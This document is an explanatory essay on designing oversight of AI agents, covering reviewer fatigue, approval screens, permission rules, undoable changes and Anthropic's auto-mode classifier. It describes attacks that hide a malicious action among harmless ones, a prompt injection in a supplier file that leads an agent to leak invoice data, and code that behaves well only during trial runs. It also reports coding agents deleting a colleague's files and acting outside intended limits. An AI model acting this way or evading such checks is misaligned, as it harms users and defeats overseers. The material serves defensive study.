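Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, called the capacity, and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. An AI model rated the risk of 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, and sending fewer than that was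 worse because more dangerous actions went unreviewed.

As Turan acknowledges, the result that some requests are better left unsent depends on the assumption that people tire this way, so the simulation can't show where the best point lies for real reviewers. It does show how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. When the filter sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

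### Approving a plan and its limits

A user can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. She does this while she is already thinking about the task, and she may notice that the agent has misunderstood it. But a sensible plan can still contain a bad command, and the agent may depart from the plan. The plan therefore needs to state checkable limits, such as whose files the agent may delete.

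Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much such limits help. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions. One instruction was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but it didn't specify whose files. An agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and its automatic checker approved the deletion. In 91 of the 384 runs, the agents made changes outside the intended limits.

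The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, for example that it could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named user and a named component. In 384 new runs, the agents proposed no actions outside these limits. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for OpenAI's Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

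The sentences came from the benchmark's own answer key, so they were always complete. Users will forget some limits, and the experiment didn't test what happens when some are missing. A company could find out how much its staff leave out by asking them to write limits for old tasks that went wrong and counting how many of those limits would have prevented the mistake.

### Requests that state consequences

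Some requests look harmless even to a careful reader because an earlier step made them dangerous. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and the request does not show what the report contains.

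The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers review requests like this one. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
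| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen stated that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the log entries supporting that statement. The screen left the reviewer to judge whether the action broke the user's instructions.

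Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging them around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. With 20 people per screen, the experiment was too small to settle whether the arrangement helps. The arrangement made no difference where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as 7 of 30 such requests were approved on each of the last two screens.

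These reviewers expected bad requests because half of the ones they saw were bad. People who see one bad request in a thousand may read the consequence statement as carelessly as they now read commands. Reviewers also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description. At 33.2 seconds per request instead of 16.3, a reviewer could handle only about 108 requests an hour instead of 220. This repair therefore works best after the office has cut the number of requests.

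A consequence statement can also be wrong, and then it may mislead people more than no statement would. In a separate test, the software that traces where files come from detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A tester should plant some false or incomplete statements and see whether reviewers open the evidence.

Software can test a programming agent's command by running it before the result is accepted. This is useful because the same command can have different effects in different projects. For example, `make clean` removes only temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, and reports which files the command changed and what it tried to send. An AI approver reads the report and keeps or discards the result.

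The method was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, each paired with a twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The AI approver blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins, because it couldn't tell them apart from the dangerous tasks and had to guess. Nobody has tested whether people would do as well with these reports, though half the reports in another set of tasks were short, at under a kilobyte or roughly 150 words. An attacker could get around the method with a program that behaves well in the trial run and does its damage later.

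### Rules that users write in advance

Rules set in advance should spare people from repeated requests, but a rule helps only if it decides a request that the person would otherwise have to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of supervising an assistant through a simulated day. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

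One group approved every action. A second group answered only the ten requests that an AI reviewer forwarded, which included all seven unwanted actions. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
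| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests to answer | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either of the other groups. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The 14.5-point difference from the automatic-review group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher had assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, but the results were similar without them.

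The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The experiment can't show why these participants approved more than the others did. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the dangerous cases were already covered. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so those reports didn't indicate that one design protected them less.

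For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked only unwanted actions that day, but they couldn't have known that in advance. For the other three categories, a blanket "never" would also have blocked actions they needed. Narrower rules might be easier to commit to, such as allowing messages to one colleague and asking about all other recipients. Before people choose a rule, the software could also show them which past actions the rule would have allowed, blocked or sent to them for approval.

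Programmers often make the opposite mistake, like the many Claude Code users whose rules allowed almost any command. An auditor can retest user-written rules on past harmful actions and count how many the rules block, how many they allow and how many they send back to the user.

### Actions that users can undo

If a user can reverse an action, she doesn't have to judge it before it happens. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of file misuse, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effect of each command and go back to an earlier state. YoloFS interrupts the user only when the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a secret key, because reading a secret can't be undone.

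Of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

Relying on the agent to undo its own actions is riskier. When Wu, Chen and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks, the agent reversed something in 66 of them, and 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing ended in harm. On another set of tasks, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval step (19.7%), because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

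Holding changes for a final review also creates a new sign-off, and a user may accept 300 file changes as carelessly as she used to approve commands. The tester should plant a damaging change in the final list to see whether the user catches it, and restore a few files to check that undo works.

### Authority to refuse without a penalty

A reviewer who sees an error but approves the decision anyway needs permission to object rather than a better screen. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the power to do so.

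The office can start by making refusal no harder than approval. Either both should require a written reason or neither should. A refused file should go to someone else for a decision, so that the reviewer doesn't create an hour of extra work for herself. It should also count towards her daily total like any other file. Managers should question her about individual refusals that turn out to be wrong only if they question wrong approvals just as often.

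*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who intends to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Telling reviewers what happened after their decisions would make those consequences feel less remote. To check whether the new policy has changed how reviewers behave, the office can again compare the verdicts they give on the record with those they give in confidence, and the gap should be smaller than before.

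Some plausible repairs don't work. Asking physicians to classify heart sounds before they saw the machine's answer, for example, didn't help them.

### Moving the decision to another person

If a reviewer can't reliably correct individual decisions, someone else may still be able to oversee the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from systemic oversight, in which people examine results over days or weeks and change the system. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a program's report on one patient, while a developer checks whether the program's accuracy is declining across many patients. The developer may spot a pattern that isn't visible in any single report, but usually too late to help the patients whose reports formed it. An office that moves its staff from signing files to analysing results should therefore keep an easy way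 for people to challenge decisions about them.

### Anthropic's automatic check

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has since become the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

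According to Anthropic, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Every other action goes to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest "allow" rules, which would let commands skip the classifier.

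The first published version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

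Anthropic changed the default partly because people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the planted-command experiment. Another reason was that, among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic had an AI model rate the harm, and used only sessions from customers who let it use their data.

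Users picked their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised, and a difference in flagging rates between the modes could reverse the result. Anthropic doesn't give those rates, but suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic could get much better evidence by randomly assigning willing users to a mode for a month.

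The classifier's miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included a set that Anthropic never received. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

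Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates on their vague tasks. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions outside the intended limits (54%), Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%. The reviewer with 400 requests would be worse off with a filter that missed 80% or 93% than with no filter. When the researchers stated the limits, the three checkers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. So an automatic check can be good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but poor at inferring what a user meant.

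Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review. Users who follow this advice will see few requests and know that each one matters, which should help them pay attention.

### Is this just trusting another model?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object to using one language model to guard another because an attacker who can manipulate the agent with hidden instructions may be able to manipulate the guard in the same way. They also argue that no model, however capable, can know what a user never said. As further evidence, they report that all 21 agent products they surveyed in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions.

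The survey is dated, since Claude Code now leaves most of those decisions to a classifier by default. The worry about manipulation is still reasonable, and Anthropic's design partly addresses it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. A hidden instruction in a web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier. But this restriction also means the classifier can lack information it needs. If an agent cancels job 4172, for example, the classifier may have no way to tell whose job that is.

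The argument about unstated wishes is harder to answer. Of the 143 actions outside the limits in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Replacing the checkers with stronger models didn't help two of the products. For Claude Code it cut the misses from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the software treats as a block.

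A person who owns the project may know the missing rule, but she can apply it only if she reads the request. Companies should compare a classifier with the reviewers they actually have, most of whom approve nearly everything. The project owner would use her knowledge better by stating the limits at the start, when one sentence can govern hundreds of actions. A classifier is also easier to test, because a company can run it on thousands of planted errors overnight. Someone other than the vendor should run those tests and repeat them after every update.

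The objection does rule out relying on the classifier alone where a mistake would be very damaging. In those cases, the company can add limits that don't depend on any model's judgment, such as not giving the agent a password to the live database.

### Removing the control and saying so

Removing a nominal review makes sense when a trial in which some cases skip it shows no difference in errors, and the office can't or won't pay for a review that would reduce them. Removal saves the reviewer's time and stops her from taking the blame for decisions she didn't influence. People outside the office also stop relying on a check that wasn't happening.

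The office should first find out what else depends on the control. Another team may have skipped its own tests because it believed that a person read every file. The signature requirement may also deter staff from submitting bad requests, in which case errors will rise some months after it is dropped. For significant decisions about people, the law may require a real human decision or a way to obtain one, so an office can't always just remove a nominal reviewer.

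An organization that removes a nominal control should tell the people who relied on it, in the place where they encountered it. New York switched off its walk buttons but left the signs up, so pedestrians kept pressing the buttons. A benefits office that stops signing its letters should state in each one that a computer program made the decision, how often the program is wrong, and how to have a person review the case. It can then ask a sample of claimants who they think made the decision. If many still believe that a caseworker read their file, the office has removed the control without correcting the belief.
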